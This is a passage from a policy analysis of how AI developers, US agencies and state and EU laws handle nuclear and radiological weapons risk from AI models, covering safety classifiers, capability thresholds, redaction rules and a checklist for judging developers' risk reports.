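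Anthropic offered its approach to other companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, it's hard to find another developer that has publicly said it uses the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's report on the 2025 nuclear workshops mentions classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard, but doesn't mention the one built with NNSA. (A keyword filter would be a poor substitute, since it would flag most news questions and miss anyone who avoided the words.)

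Companies may have adopted the classifier quietly, because publishing details of a filter can help people evade it. They may also have built their own, as Amazon did after its radiological results. Copying the classifier may also be harder than it seems, because a company would need NNSA's permission to see the indicators, staff who could handle them, and new tests on its own users' conversations.

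Later results for Anthropic's classifier are also hard to find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about 12 pages on biology. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear or radiological misuse. The omission is only weak evidence that serious attempts are rare, because the company chose the most notable cases and might have missed a nuclear one or kept it confidential.

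It is also unclear whether NNSA still helps maintain the classifier, given the Department of Energy's review of Anthropic's technology, which Salem reported. The classifier can keep running without NNSA, but its indicators came from red-teaming older Claude models. Newer models may be able to help in ways those tests didn't show, and Anthropic can't reliably update the indicators without people who know what to look for.

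## Set a threshold and report the result

Stronger safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, so a developer needs a rule for when to require them. One such rule is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model. Of seven large developers, three have a threshold that covers nuclear and radiological weapons, three have no such threshold, and OpenAI treats these weapons as a subject for research.

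| Developer | Policy and date | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No threshold since February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Subject for research |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Full threshold, shared with chemical and biological weapons |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No threshold (chemical and biological weapons only) |
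| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Full threshold, shared with chemical and biological weapons |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Full threshold, shared with chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No threshold, and no testing for them as of Grok 4 |

The last five policies are those in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some have probably changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anyone who needs a company's current position should look for a newer version.

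If a model crosses a shared threshold on biology alone, the company must strengthen its protections whatever the nuclear result is. But it may build those protections only for biology, and a filter that recognises questions about viruses won't catch questions about enrichment.

### Anthropic's change of scope

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, covered all four weapon types. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, contains both thresholds:

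- A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.
- A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams. Anthropic's examples are designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work and sharply lowering technical barriers.

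CBRN-3 required protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require a stricter level of protection, which it had not yet defined. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the CBRN-3 protections for its most advanced model before it had established that the model needed them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, narrowed the weapon thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and dropped the threshold for state programmes. One threshold covers known types of weapon and people with basic training, much as CBRN-3 did. The other covers new types of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and its example of a threat is a moderately resourced team with expert support.

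Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this scope. Its threshold for automated research could cover nuclear weapons in principle but doesn't in practice. The policy gives "weapons development" as an example of a field where very fast progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic will treat the threshold as reached only if its models could replace its own research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress itself speeds up dramatically. A model could be very useful to a state weapons programme without meeting either condition.

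A public explanation for the narrower scope is hard to find. Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The closest thing to a reason is in the legislative proposals that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research. Anthropic considers the potential harm from these to be severe, difficult to reverse and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term".

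A nuclear explosion is severe and irreversible, so if Anthropic applied the same test to nuclear weapons, it must have doubted that AI would plausibly enable them soon. That is an inference, and the company may have had another reason, such as the difficulty of testing. Its view seems to have changed, because the federal law it proposed in 2025 would have covered all four weapon types.

Anthropic no longer has a public commitment to judge each new model against a nuclear threshold, but it still works on nuclear risks. It announced its nuclear classifier only six months before version 3.0, and it was hiring an analyst for radiological and nuclear misuse in July 2026.

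### Anthropic's four criteria, applied to nuclear weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, lists the company's criteria for giving a threat priority:

1. The potential damage is high, and so is the likelihood of that damage.
2. AI has a clear role in creating the risk, beyond other technologies and existing conditions.
3. The scenario is plausible in light of history. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
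4. Other factors favour it, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and how hard it is to get early warning.

Anthropic has not published how nuclear weapons do on these criteria, so applying them is again inference.

The first criterion is about expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. The earlier example used invented chances for a group trying to build a nuclear device. With those chances, and assuming a successful attack kills 100,000 people, perfect AI help with building would add 10 expected deaths per determined group if building is already easy, and 45 if it is hard. The priority of this threat therefore depends on how hard building is, which is unsettled.

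Terrorist nuclear devices meet the second criterion poorly, because AI does little to help terrorists obtain guarded fissile material. Radiological devices meet it better, since Gupta and colleagues measured a material improvement in novices' plans. There is almost no public evidence either way for state programmes.

The historical record also differs between terrorists and states. No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear device. But terrorist attacks with biological weapons have been rare too, and most killed few people, yet Anthropic gives them priority, presumably because it sees specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. The historical objection doesn't apply to states, because several governments have built nuclear weapons and others have come close.

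Early warning is usually better for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because inventory checks can reveal missing material and satellites can photograph new plants. The warning is less reliable when inspectors lose access, as they have in Iran, and a radioactive source can be missing for weeks before anyone notices. Work on biological misuse should help somewhat with nuclear misuse, because the same monitoring systems and analysts can handle both.

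The criteria give a decent case for not making a terrorist nuclear device a top priority. The case for leaving out radiological devices is that an attack would probably not be catastrophic by Anthropic's definition, even though AI seems to help. Leaving out state programmes is the hardest to justify, because Anthropic thought them important enough to add in March 2025 and has published nothing since to explain why they stopped being important.

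### OpenAI's change of scope

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a test version from 2023, made chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats one of four tracked categories, and OpenAI graded each category from low to critical. The current version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved "Nuclear and Radiological" to a new list of research categories, which could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and advanced tests for these research categories.

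According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must meet five criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which criterion nuclear weapons fail. Their harm is clearly severe and irreversible. The most likely one is "measurable", since OpenAI believes nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI may also have doubted that AI help was plausible or novel, because it rated o1's risk as low.

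If measurability was the reason, the rule oddly lets a company stop tracking a risk, however large, because the company can't measure it. The remedy would be to ask someone who can. OpenAI seems to agree, since it points out in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law that the government has classified intelligence, CBRN expertise and secure computers that no private company can replicate.

The new list can also be seen as an improvement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed it, and admitting the need for better tests is more honest than issuing a confident rating based on weak ones. But the benefit depends on the research being done, and 18 months later it is hard to find a public threat model or new nuclear test from OpenAI.

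A revision that moves nuclear risk back to the tracked list is also hard to find. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It was still applying the framework in August, when it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

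### Laws that still cover all four weapon types

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute, under the definition, is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

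These limits are low enough to include some radiological attacks. An event like Goiânia would fall below them, but GAO's dirty-bomb scenario could exceed both, depending on whether evacuation deaths and clean-up costs count. The Act also excludes information that is available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models. This resembles the comparison used to measure uplift, though a model that finds, checks and organises public facts for a novice might still provide expert-level assistance.

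According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the framework must cover how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties, and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer must also publish a report before releasing a new model. The Act doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a company could comply by explaining why it considers nuclear risk low. But the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a good legal reason not to describe an untested risk as small.

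New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too names all four weapon types. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, finds that most of the state bills that succeeded were modest and mirrored what companies already do. But the laws now cover nuclear weapons more broadly than some companies' own policies do.

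The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory with a sufficiently capable model must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must evaluate the model for these risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more than California requires.

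METR (2025) has published an example of the framework a developer might write under the Code. Its headings include qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and estimated timelines to higher levels of risk. A team without clearances can be qualified to evaluate radiological devices, but hardly nuclear ones. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected to a proposed US federal framework in June 2026 partly because there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability.

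Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded with a compliance document separate from their better-known voluntary policies. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both cover nuclear and radiological threats. Anthropic was the first major company to describe its plans for SB 53 in detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both the California law and the European Code. Someone who reads only the voluntary policies could wrongly conclude that neither company has any duty to assess nuclear risk.

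### What a developer may withhold

California allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, adds that the developer must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The state's five-year record-keeping rule could conflict with federal secrecy law if a report contained Restricted Data, which a company without a classified setting can't lawfully store. Federal law would take precedence, but a company can avoid the conflict by leaving the classified findings with the government. Its unredacted report then contains trade secrets and safety details but no nuclear secrets.

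Developers face a similar problem when they report to European regulators. The Code expects signatories to give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, except for anything national security law forbids them to share. An American developer can therefore tell the office that NNSA tested a model, but not what the classified report contains.

Anthropic's policy lets it redact a report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but requires it to disclose that each redaction exists. Outside reviewers see everything the company can legally show them. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any of them affects their disagreements with the report. This is a strong check for most subjects, but for nuclear weapons it fails where readers need it most, because the law would also keep Restricted Data from a reviewer without a clearance. A developer could address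 this by asking the government to let a cleared reviewer from outside NNSA read the classified findings.

In its June proposals, Anthropic suggests that the public part of a risk report should let readers reach a similar conclusion to someone who has seen everything. A nuclear report usually can't meet that standard, so the company should tell readers that they have to accept the report's conclusion without being able to check it.

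A redaction can also reveal a result. If a company publishes "no concern" after three government tests and withholds the verdict after the fourth, readers will guess that the fourth test raised a concern. The company and the government should therefore agree before the first test whether to publish every verdict or none.

### The case for and against dropping the category

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards and analysis than "spreading ourselves thin". That argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for most other threats, because guards and physical barriers already protect the material, few experts can grade the answers, and those experts' time might do more good elsewhere. The money spent on nuclear testing would also pay for biology tests that a company can run and check itself.

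A threshold that nobody can test may also do harm. Readers see nuclear weapons on the list and assume that someone has checked for that risk. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. A company can rarely show this by itself for nuclear weapons, so a strict reading would have required the stronger protections for every capable model, however small the real risk.

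Critics can reply that people easily mistake an untested risk for a small one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates four threats, at levels from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It has no rating for nuclear weapons, and a reader could reasonably assume, without support from the report, that the risk from them is smaller still. A threshold also gives someone at a company the job of looking again at every new model, and a reason to maintain clearances and contacts at NNSA between tests, which are slow to rebuild.

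OpenAI stopped tracking the risk in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its thresholds in February 2026. In June, Trump rescinded the memorandum that had assigned nuclear testing of AI models to NNSA. Each decision may have been reasonable alone, but together they add to the concern because they removed most public commitments to examine nuclear risk, apart from legal duties.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. A company has to decide how much to spend on protection against nuclear misuse and how much to spend on testing whether that protection is necessary. Strong physical barriers are a good reason to spend less on protection but a much weaker reason to stop testing, because experts disagree widely and models are improving quickly. An occasional government test costs a developer little compared with a full set of nuclear safeguards, so the sensible compromise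 is to give nuclear misuse a lower priority but keep a threshold and a date for the next test.

The Future of Life Institute criticises the companies' frameworks more generally for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. A restored nuclear threshold would need all three to make much difference.

### Writing a threshold that someone can apply

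Each threat model needs its own threshold. The measures could be:

| Threat | What to measure | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device, non-state group | The chance that a group which already has material builds a working device | The model doubles that chance |
| Nuclear weapon, state programme | Time to a first weapon | The model shortens it by a quarter |
| Radiological device | The chance that a novice's attempt succeeds, allowing for source controls | The model doubles that chance |
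| Theft or sabotage at a facility | The chance of getting past all layers of security | The model raises it by half |

The numbers are invented. A developer should also set an absolute limit, so that doubling a negligible chance doesn't trigger expensive measures. For radiological devices, the developer should add a limit for economic damage.

For states, Anthropic's current threshold for new biological weapons is a useful model. An AI model reaches that threshold if it can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that a series of small improvements doesn't hide a large overall one. The wording suits nuclear weapons because a shortage of experienced people held back programmes like Libya's. A nuclear version could apply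 to an AI model that lets a state with money and ordinary engineers do without the specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

The policy also has to specify what the company does when the evidence is unclear, which will be most of the time. Suppose the threshold is a doubling, and cleared experts estimate a factor of 1.5 but can't rule out 4. The company would add protections if it went by the top of the range, but not if it went by the central estimate. Since a nuclear attack can't be undone, the top of the range seems the better guide when the protections are cheap, such as a classifier. Before a costly step like withholding a model, the company could ask for a longer test. In either case, the policy should name the person who decides.

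Protections should also depend on who might misuse the model. If a model crosses the threshold for state programmes, the developer should mainly improve security for the weights, since a classifier can't prevent misuse of a stolen model.

### A model report entry

An entry for an imaginary model, with invented results, could read:

> We assessed four threats separately, using the thresholds in our policy. NNSA tested whether the model would help a non-state group build a nuclear device. In May its experts spent 120 hours with the final model, with refusals and filters removed. The model had coding tools and a library of open papers, but no live internet access. The experts did not test help with obtaining material. Their verdict was "no concern", but NNSA has not told us how likely its test was to catch a dangerous ability. Nobody has tested whether the model would help a state programme,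 so we draw no conclusion about that. For the radiological threat, an outside firm asked 200 people without expertise to plan an attack on paper, half with the model and half with internet search only. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had AI help, and those written with the model scored 14 points higher out of 100. We can't convert this into a chance of success, so we acted as if the model had crossed our threshold. After we added filters, a second study found a difference of 3 points, which could be due to chance. Two former plant security managers tested the model on an imaginary nuclear facility. In their opinion, it saved an attacker some planning time but would not help much against guards. We have withheld the radiological plans and the scoring guide for public safety. NNSA keeps its questions, transcripts and report, which only one of our employees has read. We will arrange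 new tests by next May, or sooner if we give the model an important new tool, if its score on our unclassified questions rises by 10 points, or if someone finds a new way around the filters.

The entry is useful mainly because it records what nobody tested. A company with no government partner could use the same form and write "nobody with access to Restricted Data has tested this model" in the second paragraph.

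### A checklist for judging a report

A reader without a clearance can't check a nuclear finding, but can check whether the developer has given enough information to support its conclusion.

- **Who tested the model?** For nuclear devices, look for NNSA or another body that knows the secret answers. For radiological devices, qualified outside experts may be enough. Check whether the testers also buy from the company or depend on it for income.
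- **What access did they have?** The report should give the model version, whether its refusals and filters were on, which tools it had and how long the testers worked.
- **Which actor and which step did they test?** The report should name both, because "no CBRN uplift" is too broad to mean much.
- **What did they compare the model with?** Look for a baseline such as people with internet search only, not just last year's model.
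- **Could the test have found a problem?** Look for an estimate of how often it would catch a dangerous model. If there is none, the conclusion should be cautious.
- **What did the company withhold, and who has seen it?** A good report names the kind of material and the reason, and identifies someone independent who has read it. Be suspicious if the company published earlier verdicts but not the latest one.
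- **What would reopen the question?** The report should give a date or an event that leads to a new test. If it gives neither, treat the finding as applying only to the model that the testers used.
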